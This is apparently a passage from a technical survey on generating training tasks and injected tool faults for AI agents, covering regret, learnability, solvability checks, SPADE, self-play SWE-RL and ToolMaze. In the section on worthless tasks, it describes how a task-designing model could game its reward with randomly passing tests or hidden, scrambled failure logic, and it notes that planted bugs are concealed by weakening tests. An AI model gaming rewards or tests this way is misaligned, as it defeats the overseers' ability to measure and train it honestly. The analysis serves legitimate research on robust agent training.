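Their alternative, Maximised Negative Advantage, detects predictions that rise and then fall. Suppose L is down and the refund agent expects to score 0.4. It finds the order through the other lookup tool, S, and its prediction rises to 0.9. Then it calls the wrong tool repeatedly and fails. If the environment is deterministic and the predictions are accurate, the best policy could have reached the same point and scored at least 0.9 on average from there. The agent's regret is therefore at least 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, even though it has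 not completed the task in this run. The full score averages many such comparisons over different starting steps and distances ahead.

The score can be misleading when the agent's predictions are too optimistic. If R is down and the agent doesn't know it, its prediction will also rise to 0.9 when it finds the order, then fall sharply when it tries to pay, giving an unwinnable episode a high score. Mead and colleagues deal with this by setting the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved.

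Their results in mazes with keys and locked doors are a reason for caution about learnability. Sampling for Learnability did poorly there, and PLR did extremely poorly with either of the older estimates. PLR with the new score was the best of the methods that select from random levels. Mead and colleagues suggest that the final outcome alone may give too little information about a complex task. Another likely reason, which also held PAIRED back, is that a new agent can't use the key yet, so these mazes rank with the impossible ones on learnability.

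The best results came from combining the new score with a designer that builds the maze while the agent explores it. This combination's lead grew with the size of the maze, but training took about four times as long. The equivalent fault injector would wait until the agent first calls a tool to decide whether that tool works, so it wouldn't waste faults on tools the agent never uses.

### Impossible or merely rare?

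Learnability and the correction in Maximised Negative Advantage both give no credit to a task the agent has never solved. A longer run of failures is stronger evidence that the task is unsolvable.

If an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent try, it fails all *n* tries with probability (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest success rate that the failures have not ruled out at 95% confidence:

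p = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* this upper bound is close to 3/*n*.

| Tries, all failed | Upper bound on success rate | 3/*n* | Chance that a 20% task fails every try | Chance that a 5% task fails every try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% | 41% | 81% |
| 8 | 31% | 38% | 17% | 66% |
| 16 | 17% | 19% | 3% | 44% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 0.1% | 21% |
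| 60 | 4.9% | 5% | almost 0 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Eight tries are therefore too few to distinguish a success rate of 0% from one of 20%. It takes 14 failures in a row to rule out 20% and 299 to rule out 1%, and no number of failures can establish that the rate is exactly zero.

Whether this matters depends on how many tasks were impossible to begin with. Suppose a tester has 1,000 tasks, of which 100 are impossible, and the agent solves each of the other 900 in 20% of its tries. After eight tries at each task, the agent will have no successes on the 100 impossible tasks and about 151 of the solvable ones. If the tester discards every task with no successes, about 60% of the discarded tasks will be solvable, and these are the hard tasks that fault search is supposed to find.

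More tries fix this, and the tester can limit the number of extra runs by retrying only the doubtful tasks. Giving all 1,000 tasks 60 tries would take 60,000 runs. Giving each task eight tries, and then giving the 251 tasks without a success up to 52 more, would take at most about 21,000 runs and recover practically all the solvable tasks.

Repeated runs only bound the success rate of one particular agent, while solvability depends on every course of action open to it. An agent that never tries S will fail all of a thousand runs when L is down, and the tester will conclude with great confidence that its success rate is below 0.3%, even though the task is easy. To find out that the task is easy, the tester needs a different agent, a better prompt or a list of the routes.

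As with PAIRED's antagonist, a success is much stronger evidence than a failure. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) bases a training method on this asymmetry. Its agents have to keep a simulated system safe, for example by not hitting the car in front, under conditions that may make safety impossible. If the system is deterministic, one safe run proves that the conditions are feasible.

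The method keeps a permanent record of the conditions that some policy has survived. It then trains a classifier on a mixture of this record, where every label is "feasible", and the current agent's runs, where the failures may be misleading. Impossible conditions never receive a "feasible" label, so an ideal classifier never labels them feasible. Suppose 80% of the training examples come from the record, and a particular condition makes up the same share of each source. If the current agent always fails under that condition, the classifier should still give it an 80% probability of being feasible, whereas ordinary training on recent results would give it zero.

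So and colleagues also keep exploring conditions that no policy has survived yet, and rehearse previously solved conditions on which the current agent has become worse. On difficult starting conditions, their agents stayed safe in over 50% more cases than agents trained with the best existing method. I would copy this for fault search. If every attempt at a task failed, leaving it out of the current training batch loses nothing, because those attempts give no training signal, but deleting the task permanently assumes that the agent will never improve.

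### How often random combinations are impossible

In the example above, only a tenth of the tasks were impossible, but the proportion can be far higher when a generator chooses the task and the environment separately. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, using grid worlds with rooms, doors, keys and coloured objects. The tasks were short sequences of instructions, such as going to a ball and then to a red square.

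They wrote a program to check whether each combination was solvable. It works out which objects the agent can reach, then considers the locked doors that the agent could open with a reachable key, and repeats. It has to keep track of different orders of actions, because opening a door can make a later instruction impossible. If the only green door starts out locked and the agent opens it, the agent can no longer go to "a locked green door".

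When the generator chose tasks and levels independently, only 2.7% of the combinations were solvable. When it restricted the instructions to objects present in the level, 83.4% were solvable. The rest were unsolvable for less obvious reasons, such as a key being behind the door it opened.

Longer tasks made things worse. These are the percentages of solvable combinations in the largest levels, with six rooms and 17 to 20 objects:

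| Steps in the task | Independent choice | Instructions restricted to objects in the level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 85.8% |
| 2 | 10.6% | 80.9% |
| 3 | 4.2% | 78.5% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 76.8% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 75.1% |

With independent choice, each extra step cut the solvable share by a factor of two to three, because each step could mention something that wasn't there. A tester who picks agent tasks from one list and broken tools from another runs a similar risk, since a longer task usually needs more tools and a random outage is more likely to hit one that has no substitute.

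Agents that trained on random combinations learned to solve almost nothing when 2.7% of the combinations were solvable, but solved about 92% of the hand-designed test problems when 83.4% were. Robust PLR and ACCEL performed well with either generator and gained only one to three percentage points from the better one. The share of solvable combinations in their buffers gradually rose to nearly 100%.

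Both methods used maximum Monte Carlo, the estimate that Rutherford and colleagues criticise. The two findings are consistent because the estimate is bad for identifying tasks the agent has mastered but good for filtering out tasks it has never solved. If most random tasks are impossible, filtering matters much more, and wrongly discarded tasks are less of a problem. Suppose 27 of 1,000 tasks are solvable, and the agent succeeds at each of those 20% of the time. Discarding every task it fails eight times in a row would wrongly remove only four or five on average, along with more than 970 impossible ones. Fixing the generator first is still better, since restricting tasks to objects that exist takes far less computation than running an agent thousands of times on tasks about missing objects.

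### Regret that no agent can remove

Even a perfect estimate of regret can lead the designer to choose a useless task, as with the two T-mazes that look the same to the agent. Regret that comes from information the agent lacks, as it does here, is irreducible.

Beukman and colleagues also tested this with a game of 64 levers, one of which is correct. In some levels the agent can see which lever is correct. Pulling it scores 1 and pulling any other scores −1, so regret is at most 2. In the other levels the answer is hidden and the scores are ten times larger. The best policy for each hidden level pulls the correct lever and scores 10, while an agent that has to guess averages about −9.7. Its regret is therefore almost 20, and training cannot reduce it.

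A designer rewarded for regret therefore almost always chooses levels that hide the answer. In the experiment, an agent trained with Robust PLR guessed correctly on these levels about once in 64 tries, the best possible rate. It also failed on levels that showed the answer, which it had almost never practised. Its policy was still optimal under minimax regret.

ReMiDi, which fixes the agent's behaviour in the worst levels and then removes those levels from the designer's options, did equally well on the hidden levels and scored perfectly on the visible ones. Beukman and colleagues saw the same pattern with simulated walking robots, where the designer could also choose levels that demanded a specific action without revealing it. On ordinary walking, robots trained with ReMiDi averaged between 193 and 344 points, depending on the type of robot, while those trained with Robust PLR averaged between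 −50 and 126.

They designed these experiments to contain a lot of irreducible regret, and acknowledge that it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that the usual estimates of regret are inaccurate, so better estimates could make the problem more common.

For example, suppose again that a silent fault leaves L showing a payment of $60 and S showing $40, that each tool is equally likely to be the faulty one, and that no other tool can settle which is right. A correct refund scores 1, a wrong one −1, and escalation 0.3. An agent that guesses averages 0, so escalating is better. But the best policy for each world uses the correct record and scores 1, so an agent that escalates still has a regret of 0.7. Now suppose the same agent handles an outage of L correctly 60% of the time and scores 0 otherwise. Its regret there is only 0.4. The designer will keep sending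 the agent conflicting records, which it already handles as well as it can, and never return to the outage, where it could still improve.

ReMiDi would settle the agent's response to conflicting records first and then move on to the outage. But the method preserves the agent's behaviour in every situation that could have come up in the earlier levels, including "L shows $60". If the agent learned to check S at that point, it has to do so in ordinary episodes too, where the extra call may be unnecessary. The method also requires knowing which situations could have come up, which is easy to calculate in a small game but hard with a language model and real tools.

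Learnability, by contrast, gives the task its maximum score of 0.25 while the agent guesses, because guesses succeed half the time. Once the agent learns to escalate, its success rate falls to zero and the task drops out, as the tester wants. But this depends on the penalty for wrong refunds. If a wrong refund and an escalation both earn a reward of 0, guessing is the best policy and the task keeps its maximum score indefinitely. Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure, which excludes hidden random faults. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues suspect that every scoring rule may have some version of this problem.

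Changing the task is usually simpler. If the agent can also open a ledger of the original payment, it can find out which record is wrong, so its regret becomes reducible. If no such check is possible, the tester can compare the agent with the best policy that has the same information, which here is to escalate. The agent then has zero regret once it escalates.

### A threshold for what counts as feasible

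Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, return to the adversary that simply tries to make the agent score low, but restrict where it may do so. The tester chooses a threshold score λ. An environment θ is feasible if the best policy for it can reach the threshold on average:

U(best policy for θ, θ) ≥ λ.

When an environment is in the feasible set, the adversary's reward rises as the agent does worse. The adversary receives a large fixed penalty for any environment outside the set, whatever the agent does. To check feasibility, the program trains a separate evaluator agent on each environment the adversary proposes and tests whether the evaluator reaches λ, so nobody has to list the feasible environments in advance.

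In their introductory example, an adversary hides a bowl in one of three cabinets. The left one is easy to reach, the middle one is harder, and the right one is locked. The agent must decide whether to search without knowing where the bowl is, and it loses points for a failed search. An ordinary adversary uses the locked cabinet, so the agent learns never to search. With a threshold of 1 and a penalty of 500, the adversary switches to the middle cabinet and the agent learns always to search. Unlike a regret designer, this adversary still has an incentive to choose the hardest feasible case after the agent has learned to handle it as well as possible.

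Lanier and colleagues compared the method with three alternatives: an unrestricted minimax adversary, random environments and an adversary rewarded for regret. They trained all the agents with the same learning algorithms and judged them on the worst feasible environment.

In the first test, the agent searched a small platform surrounded by lava for a goal it couldn't see. It lost 1 point per step, up to 20 steps, and 15 points for entering the lava, which ended the episode. The adversary could put the goal in the lava, where no policy could reach the threshold of −10. Against the minimax adversary, the agent learned to jump straight into the lava, since this lost fewer points than searching for a goal it couldn't reach. It learned the same thing from random goals, because most of them were in the lava. The regret adversary mostly chose reachable goals, but not the mixture that best prepared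 the agent for the worst of them. The agent trained with a threshold did best.

The other tests used three simulated robots, with three thresholds for each, and an adversary that controlled the horizontal forces on their bodies. The minimax adversary made learning fail every time. The threshold method did well at every setting, while random forces and regret did well only at some. This is good evidence that the restriction works, at least when the agents are judged by the same threshold used in training.

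Training the evaluators takes a lot of compute. To find the true feasible sets for their own tests, Lanier and colleagues tried 121 combinations of force settings with seven training runs each, or 847 runs per robot. The method itself needs only one evaluator for each environment the adversary proposes, but the adversary chooses environments by random search, which would struggle with a large space of faults. An evaluator that hasn't trained long enough will also fall below the threshold on a feasible environment, just as a weak antagonist can fail a solvable task.

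The choice of λ is harder. Lanier and colleagues suggest the lowest average score that an agent acting optimally would get in any condition it is likely to meet after deployment. That requires a fair idea of those conditions, which is often what the tester lacks. For the refund agent, suppose a refund through L scores 1, a refund through S scores 0.9 because it takes an extra call, and escalation scores 0.3:

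| Threshold λ | Single permanent faults allowed | The adversary's choice against an ideal agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | L, S and R | R, because the agent can only escalate |
| 0.5 | L and S | L, because the agent has to take the longer route |
| 0.95 | S | S, although it makes no difference to the agent |

Any threshold above 0.3 and up to 0.9 gives the useful result in the middle row. The range is wide because a completed refund scores much higher than the next best outcome. A running robot's scores have no such gap, so a slightly different threshold can admit or exclude many environments. A threshold is easier to choose for agent tests with a clear definition of success, but partial credit can close the gap.

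A threshold also doesn't solve the problem of hidden information, because each evaluator trains on a single environment. In the example with conflicting records, each evaluator learns which tool to trust and scores close to 1, so both environments count as feasible. A tester could catch this by training one evaluator on both environments without revealing which is which. That evaluator's best option would be to escalate, and its score of 0.3 would fall below a threshold of 0.5.

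## SPADE and self-play bug injection: language models that design the tasks

The designers described so far choose values for a fixed set of parameters, such as the positions of walls or the strength of a force. A language model can instead write the whole task as a program. This allows far more variety but makes solvability harder to establish, because no practical test can determine whether an arbitrary program has a winning sequence of actions.

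In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) train one language model to both design tasks and solve them. As the designer, it writes an environment as a Python program, with one function that starts an episode and another that takes an action and returns the result. As the agent, it acts in the environment without seeing the code. Some environments are text games. Others simulate a service such as a bank or a support desk, with tools to call and a user who gives one instruction at a time.

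### A hint in place of the antagonist

After writing an environment, the model gets a second prompt with the source code and instructions to write a hint of a few sentences. The hint should give the key insight or strategy and the expected answer format, but not the exact answer. In a tool-use task, the hint is a step-by-step plan, such as looking up a record, updating it and then reconciling the result. The agent still has to find the right arguments by calling the tools.

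The agent then plays 16 episodes with the hint and 16 without it:

estimated regret = average score with the hint − average score without it.

Suppose the refund agent always calls lookup tool L and never tries the other lookup tool, S. When L is down, the agent scores 0. With the hint "you can also find an order through the customer's email address", it scores 1, so the estimated regret is 1. When the payment tool R is down, the agent scores 0 with or without a hint, so the estimated regret is 0 and the designer gets no reward.

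PAIRED needed an antagonist that was better at the task. In SPADE, the same model attempts the task with and without a hint, and its advantage comes from the hint rather than from greater skill. The designer can therefore earn a reward for a fault on L even if no agent has ever tried S, as long as the hint writer finds S in the code. SPADE also compares two averages, so a lucky success counts for less than it did under PAIRED.

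A hint doesn't help an agent that lacks the skill to follow it, so the estimated regret can be zero even when the task is solvable. A hint can even make the agent perform worse. For the two smaller models in the study, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the estimate was negative for long stretches of training, although true regret can't be negative.

### The reward is mostly a success rate

Regret makes up only 40% of the designer's reward. The program counts negative regret estimates as zero and divides the rest by 0.15 to get a score between 0 and 1, so an estimate of 0.15 apparently earns the full score. The other 60% depends on the agent's success rate without the hint. This part is at its maximum for rates between 0.4 and 0.6 and falls to zero over the next 0.25 on either side.

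If the success rate stays constant while the agent trains, the main cases work out as follows:

| Environment | Success without hint | Success with hint | Regret part | Success-rate part | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Already mastered | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved only with the hint | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Solved half the time, hint useless | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
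| Solved half the time, hint decisive | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The third row has the largest possible regret, yet it earns less than the fourth, where the hint makes no difference. In practice, the success rate determines which tasks are acceptable and regret helps to choose among them, which is roughly how Liu and colleagues describe the combination. The choice is noisy because, if an agent succeeds half the time with or without the hint, luck produces a gap of at least 0.15 in about 19% of cases.

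### What the generated code has to pass

A game only has to load, start and get through a few test actions without crashing. The designer gets up to five attempts to write one that does.

Tool-use environments go through two more checks. The first runs every success criterion on the starting state under several random seeds and rejects the environment if any criterion crashes under every seed. The second uses a language model to look for criteria that are impossible for the agent to meet, are already met at the start, or require information that no instruction or tool provides.

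The designer's prompt also warns about common mistakes. One example is a refund tool that searches for a refund by an ID that no other tool stores, so it can never succeed. Another is a user who asks for a visit "next week" when the criterion requires a specific date.

Under its prompt, the designer must write down a solution and trace it mentally before finishing, but none of the checks described in the paper runs that solution. This seems like a missed opportunity, because one successful run would prove that the task is solvable, at least from that starting state.

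Some faulty tasks get through. In a banking environment from early in training, the user asks to pay an invoice from the checking account, but the criterion checks only that the invoice was paid, not which account the money came from. In a support-desk environment from near the end, the first instruction is to find all new high-priority tickets. The criterion counts those tickets in the database, which searching doesn't change, so it gives the same result whether or not the agent searched. The prompt explicitly prohibits this kind of criterion.

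Still, a language model that graded all the games from the main run judged 97% to 98% of them well-posed.

### Results and ablations

Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on the games, with 24 environments in each of 400 rounds. They compared SPADE with two fixed sources of training tasks. One was a pool that the same model had written in advance. The other was RLVE, a set of 400 hand-built environments with adjustable difficulty. These are the average scores on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, code and puzzles, none of which the designer saw:

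| Training | 4B model | 8B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| Fixed pool by the same model | 39.9 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| RLVE | 42.5 | 53.8 | 53.0 |
| SPADE | 44.1 | 55.5 | 58.3 |

The gains were largest on puzzles that resemble the games. The 30B model gained 18.3 points on generated mathematics puzzles but only about one point on each of two competition mathematics tests.

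The ablations used the 30B model and removed parts of the system, including the memory and the corpus. The memory shows the designer earlier environments with high regret. The corpus is a set of 15,000 documents from which each new environment takes its subject.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| Reward for deviating from the agent's usual success rate | 55.9 |
| No corpus | 53.5 |
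| No memory | 53.2 |
| Fixed pool by GPT-5.5, a stronger model | 53.0 |
| Untrained model | 50.2 |
| No memory and no training for the designer | 40.5 |

Training the designer clearly matters, because the two versions without memory differ only in whether the designer learns, and their scores are 12.7 points apart. The evidence for hints is much weaker, because no version used the success-rate part of the reward alone. The second row replaces the whole reward with one that can score mastered and hopeless tasks equally, so it is a poor comparison. The smaller models also gained more than five points even though their regret estimates were often negative.

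On tool use, the 30B model rose from 49.0 to 54.7 on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, from 49.0 to 52.6 on τ²-bench and from 62.0 to 75.9 on ACEBench-Agent. For these tool-use experiments, Liu and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on fixed environments. They only quoted published scores of other systems, which had different training data. The results therefore show that the training helped, but not that adapting the tasks to the agent contributed to the gains.

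### Bugs with a known repair

A designer can also create a task by breaking something that works. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a 32-billion-parameter model a code repository with its dependencies installed, but no information about its tests. The model finds the tests and works out how to run them. It then plants a bug by deleting code or undoing an earlier change, and removes or weakens some tests to hide the bug.

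The same model then tries to repair the code. Its instructions contain the original versions of the weakened tests, and it succeeds if all the relevant tests pass. The repository's history is gone by then, so the model can't look up the missing code.

A program first checks that the test files exist and that the test results are readable. It then accepts the bug only if:

- a minimum number of tests pass on the original code
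- the bug changes a minimum number of files and makes a minimum number of those tests fail
- weakening the tests makes some of the failures disappear
- every changed file contributes to the bug, meaning that restoring that file alone makes at least one failing test pass.

The original code passes the tests and the bug is a recorded edit to it, so reversing the edit always gives a repair that passes, provided the tests give the same result every time. This guarantee is much stronger than SPADE's because it doesn't depend on any agent's success. It covers only passing the tests, though, and *SWE-growth* (2026), a related system for training on planted bugs, warns that passing tests doesn't guarantee a correct or secure patch.

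### The reward for a planted bug

The model tries to repair each bug several times, typically eight. If *s* is the share of successful attempts, the reward for planting the bug is

- −1 if the bug fails the validity checks
- −0.8 if *s* is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8*s* otherwise.

| Solve rate *s* | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | fixed penalty | −0.8 |
| 0.2 | 1 − 1.8 × 0.2 | 0.64 |
| 1 | fixed penalty | −0.8 |

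The formula appears to favour bugs that the solver almost never repairs, but eight attempts can't distinguish these from bugs it never repairs. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the expected reward is

1 − 1.8*p* − 1.8(1 − *p*)⁸.

The last term is the cost of eight failures in a row. A bug with a 5% chance of repair goes unsolved 66% of the time and earns −0.28 on average. The expected reward peaks at 0.37, when *p* is about 0.26. (Wei and colleagues put the peak at around 0.2.)

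Repeated failures in a maze or a tool-use task could mean that the task is impossible. A planted bug always has a repair, so repeated failures to fix it mean only that it is too hard for the current solver. The model still receives the penalty of 0.8 for planting such a bug, but the penalty for an invalid bug is larger.

Wei and colleagues also reuse failed repairs. They apply one on top of the original bug and give the resulting code to the solver as a new task. The new task is solvable because reversing both edits restores working code. It also looks more like a mistake a programmer might make than a missing function does. They stop after one such step because further steps would be more likely to duplicate existing bugs.

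Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real software problems. The self-play model consistently scored higher than a model trained on human-written problem descriptions and tests from the same repositories. Training only on repairing bugs from earlier runs did worse than self-play, and training only on planting bugs lowered the score.

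Rewarding bugs by their solve rate worked only slightly better than rewarding every valid bug equally, probably because one noisy number carries little information about how to write a better bug. The instructions for planting bugs had a clearer effect. A simple request for bugs produced trivial ones, such as changing a variable from 0 to 1, and gave the worst results. Telling the model to delete substantial pieces of code worked better, and mixing deletions with reversed historical changes worked best. This suggests that a fault tester should get the validity checks and the variety of faults right before spending much effort on the reward.

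### COvolve: a minimax adversary behind a solvability check

*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) keeps the minimax reward and excludes impossible environments with separate checks. GPT-5.2 writes both the environments and the policies as Python programs. In each round, it proposes several modified versions of the latest environment, and COvolve keeps the one where the existing policies score lowest. The model then writes a new policy for that environment.

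The opponent in this comparison is a weighted mixture of all the policies so far, with the weights chosen to maximize its lowest average score on any environment. This helps prevent the system from forgetting how to handle earlier environments. In an unfamiliar town in a driving simulator, the mixture succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 62% for the latest policy alone, though these results come from only two runs. On three standard maze tasks, both succeeded every time.

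The strength of the checks depends on the domain:

| Domain | Protection against impossible environments |
|---|---|
| Mazes with keys and doors | a search for a route to the goal, plus functions that place keys where the agent can reach them |
| Navigation around obstacles | a search on a grid, with obstacles enlarged by the agent's radius |
| Driving | instructions in the prompt to keep the route feasible, and a ban on large vehicles that might block it |

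In the mazes, the designer must use the checking functions as given and may retry a layout up to 1,000 times. The driving rules are much weaker because the designer itself must judge whether a careful driver could avoid every collision.

Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that unrestricted environments can be infeasible and suggest minimax regret as a future improvement. But with a reliable search, the check has an advantage over regret because it can approve a solvable task that no current policy completes. Under the rule that protects R and one lookup tool, the refund agent's adversary could also use the minimax reward.

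### When a hint reveals too much

A hint can make an unfair task look fair, because the hint's writer sees the source code and the agent doesn't. Suppose again that L shows a payment of $60, S shows $40, and no tool reveals which is right. The agent scores only if it refunds the correct amount, so an agent that guesses succeeds half the time.

If the program always corrupts L, the hint can be "when the records disagree, trust the email lookup". The prompt allows this hint because it gives a strategy without stating the amount. The agent's success rate rises from 0.5 to 1, and the designer receives the maximum reward, 1.0. With enough practice, the agent may learn to trust S in this environment, but that will hurt it in the next one if S is the corrupted tool.

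If the program instead picks the corrupted tool at random in each episode, a fixed hint can't identify which one to trust. The regret falls to zero, but the success rate is still 0.5, so the designer gets a reward of 0.6.

In one of SPADE's own examples, a game about optical fibre, the hint gave the agent the right pattern of measurements "almost outright", as Liu and colleagues put it, and the average score rose from 0 to 1. This shows that the agent could carry out the solution once it had the pattern, but not that it could have discovered the pattern by itself.

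Their theory assumes this problem doesn't arise. They prove that at any pure-strategy equilibrium, the agent without hints does as well as possible in every valid environment. The proof assumes that every hint leads to the best score achievable without one, and that the agent can learn to reproduce its hinted behaviour unaided. Neither assumption holds for conflicting records. The proof also treats the hints as fixed, so it doesn't cover a designer that learns to write hints that widen the gap.

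For tool-use tasks, the main protection is the language model that screens for information the agent can't obtain. A tester could apply the same standard to the hint, allowing only facts that the agent could learn from its instructions or a tool call. "You can search by email address" would pass because the agent can read the description of S, but "Trust the email lookup" would not.

### Solvable but worthless

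A task can be solvable and have the ideal success rate, yet teach the solver nothing. Wei and colleagues describe how a designer could deliberately produce such tasks by adding a test that passes at random 26% of the time. The designer would then earn the best possible average reward whatever the solver did.

Requiring the tests to be deterministic doesn't fully solve this. A test could always accept the original code and judge any other code by a pseudo-random number computed from its text. Reversing the bug would remain a guaranteed solution, but almost every other repair would pass or fail by chance. If the designer couldn't change the tests, it could hide the random failure in the program and scramble the rest of the code so that the solver couldn't find it.

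Even without trickery, a designer could settle on one kind of problem and adjust only its difficulty. Wei and colleagues give the example of long multiplication, where the designer adds digits whenever the solver improves. For the refund agent, the designer could keep increasing the number of failed calls before R recovers, so that the agent always gives up about half the time but practises only waiting.

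Wei and colleagues don't report that their model used these theoretical strategies, but they recommend limiting self-play, keeping the designer close to its original instructions and giving it a large variety of real code to work from. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) takes a similar precaution by mixing real bugs into training.

SPADE's ablation without the corpus came close to the second problem in practice. Late in training, the designer wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row, changing little except the layout. This version produced an effective 4 different environments per 100, compared with 68 for full SPADE. Versions that kept the corpus stayed diverse even without memory or designer training. Regret and success rates are measured one task at a time, so neither penalizes a designer for repeating itself.

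### From designed tasks to tool faults

These systems design tasks or bugs before the agent starts. None searches for faults to inject into a working tool during an episode, so their results don't show that similar training would make an agent better at handling outages.

SPADE comes closest. About one in five of its tool-use environments contains an obstacle, such as a locked card or an unavailable support agent, that the agent has to notice and work around. One of its four task types, used for about a seventh of the prompts, includes a request that none of the ordinary tools can satisfy. The agent can complete this step only by calling a special tool to decline the request, which is a simple form of escalation. But the prompt requires tools to behave deterministically, which rules out random outages, and most errors in its examples come from a bad argument or a missing precondition.

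Hint-based regret should transfer fairly easily. A tester could run the agent twice under the same fault schedule, once with a hint about another route and once without, and look for faults where the hint makes a large difference. This would roughly double the number of runs but wouldn't need a second trained agent.

The check that every changed file contributes to the bug can also be adapted to find redundant faults. If a tester disables L and R together, restoring L alone doesn't help, so the fault on L is redundant and the tester can drop it. But this check doesn't test fairness. With L and S both down, restoring either one makes the task solvable, so both faults pass, even though the agent can't win while both are down.

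The guarantee from reversing an edit doesn't transfer to most tool faults. A tester can always remove a fault, which proves that the original task was solvable, but the agent usually can't. A coding agent can rewrite a deleted function, and an agent with server access may be able to correct a bad configuration file. The refund agent can't repair R, so it needs a route that already exists in the environment.

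## ToolMaze and RetryRealistic: alternative paths built in before the fault

A tester can ensure that a route around a fault exists by building the route before placing the fault. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) do this with ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks for agents that call tools. A program lists every valid way to complete each task before any fault is added.

### From a graph to a task

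ToolMaze draws on 270 simulated tools, such as weather lookups, currency converters and flight bookings. A language model combines several of them into a graph without cycles, in which each node is a tool call and each arrow passes the output of one call to the input of another. In the refund task, an arrow would run from the lookup tool L to the payment tool R, because R needs the order that L finds.

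ToolMaze has 126 groups of tools, or short chains of tools, that can replace one another. The program enumerates the alternatives and the possible call orders to find every valid path. After that, a language model writes a user request to fit the graph. A second model sees only the request and tries to identify the tools needed, and ToolMaze keeps the task only if the answer matches the graph.

The list accounts only for the recorded alternatives, and an agent might find a workaround that nobody recorded. The task would still be solvable, but the scoring could reject a legitimate solution.

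The tasks come in four levels of complexity, with 100 tasks in each:

| Level | Shape of the task | Valid paths per task | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | a single chain of calls | 1 | 5.3 calls |
| C2 | one step has a simple substitute | 2 | 5.8 calls |
| C3 | two different chains of tools can do one step | 2 | 6.7 calls |
| C4 | several steps have alternatives | 6 on average | 11 calls |

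The refund task has the shape of C2, because the other lookup tool, S, can replace L.

Faults in ToolMaze are either loud (an error message) or silent, and either transient or permanent. Transient faults affect only the first call to the tool. The wording of a loud error suggests how long the fault will last, such as "Too Many Requests" for a transient fault and "Tool Permanently Removed" for a permanent one. Silent faults give no such hint, but they must be detectable by common sense, like a negative price or a count of ten items alongside an empty list. Two records showing $60 and $40 would not qualify if each amount were plausible by itself. This requirement means ToolMaze largely avoids episodes in which the agent can only guess.

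### One fault per group

When a task has alternative tools, ToolMaze puts the fault on whichever one the agent calls first and leaves the others working. If the refund agent calls L first, L fails and S works, and the reverse happens if it calls S first. A fault fixed on L in advance would miss every agent that started with S.

This rule guarantees that one lookup tool works, but it can't protect R, which is a cutting set by itself. ToolMaze also needs to restrict faults in tasks with alternatives to the steps that have them, which would leave R intact.

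Suppose the agent had a second payment tool, R2. In C4 tasks, ToolMaze applies the rule to each group separately, so it could break one lookup tool and one payment tool in the same run. The four tools have 16 possible combinations of permanent outages, and the rule allows exactly the nine that leave a path to the refund. A fault budget of one would allow only five of those nine, while a budget of two would allow all nine plus the two pairs that block the refund, {L, S} and {R, R2}. With three interchangeable lookup tools, the rule would be stricter than necessary, since it would never break two of the three.

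The guarantee also depends on the alternative chains sharing no tools. If two chains ended in the same tool, a permanent fault on that tool would break both. The instructions for generating C3 tasks therefore specify chains that are distinct from end to end.

ToolMaze's C1 tasks have no alternatives, so the fault hits a fixed tool. If the fault is transient, the agent should retry. If it is permanent, the agent succeeds by stopping and reporting the problem, and fails if it carries on with the later steps.

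### What a warning reveals

Zhu and colleagues gave each agent up to 25 steps and ran it with two prompts. One contained ordinary instructions. The other warned that tools may fail, suggested checking whether returned data made sense, mentioned that different combinations of tools might work, and told the agent to stop if none did. These are the success rates for three strong models, before and after adding the warning:

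| Model | No fault | Loud, transient | Loud, permanent | Silent, transient | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 49% → 76% | 27% → 40% | 6% → 28% | 6% → 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70% | 68% → 71% | 35% → 47% | 12% → 26% | 10% → 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 60% → 65% | 30% → 43% | 7% → 43% | 9% → 34% |

The warning changes neither the tools nor the faults, so if an agent completes a task with the warning and fails without it, the episode must have had a working path all along. This is the same reasoning as SPADE's comparison of runs with and without a hint, but the warning is general and doesn't point to a particular tool. In the clearest case, the warning raised Claude's success rate on C2 tasks with silent permanent faults from 7% to 48%. Apparently, at least 41 of those 100 episodes were solvable but Claude had been failing them.

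The reasoning works only if success means completing the task, so the C1 tasks have to come out. Separating them changes the picture considerably:

| Model | Permanent fault | Tasks with one path (C1) | Tasks with alternatives (C2 to C4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | loud | 6% → 21% | 34% → 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | silent | 3% → 12% | 7% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | loud | 5% → 39% | 45% → 49% |
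| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | silent | 0% → 6% | 13% → 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | loud | 9% → 60% | 37% → 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | silent | 5% → 54% | 10% → 27% |

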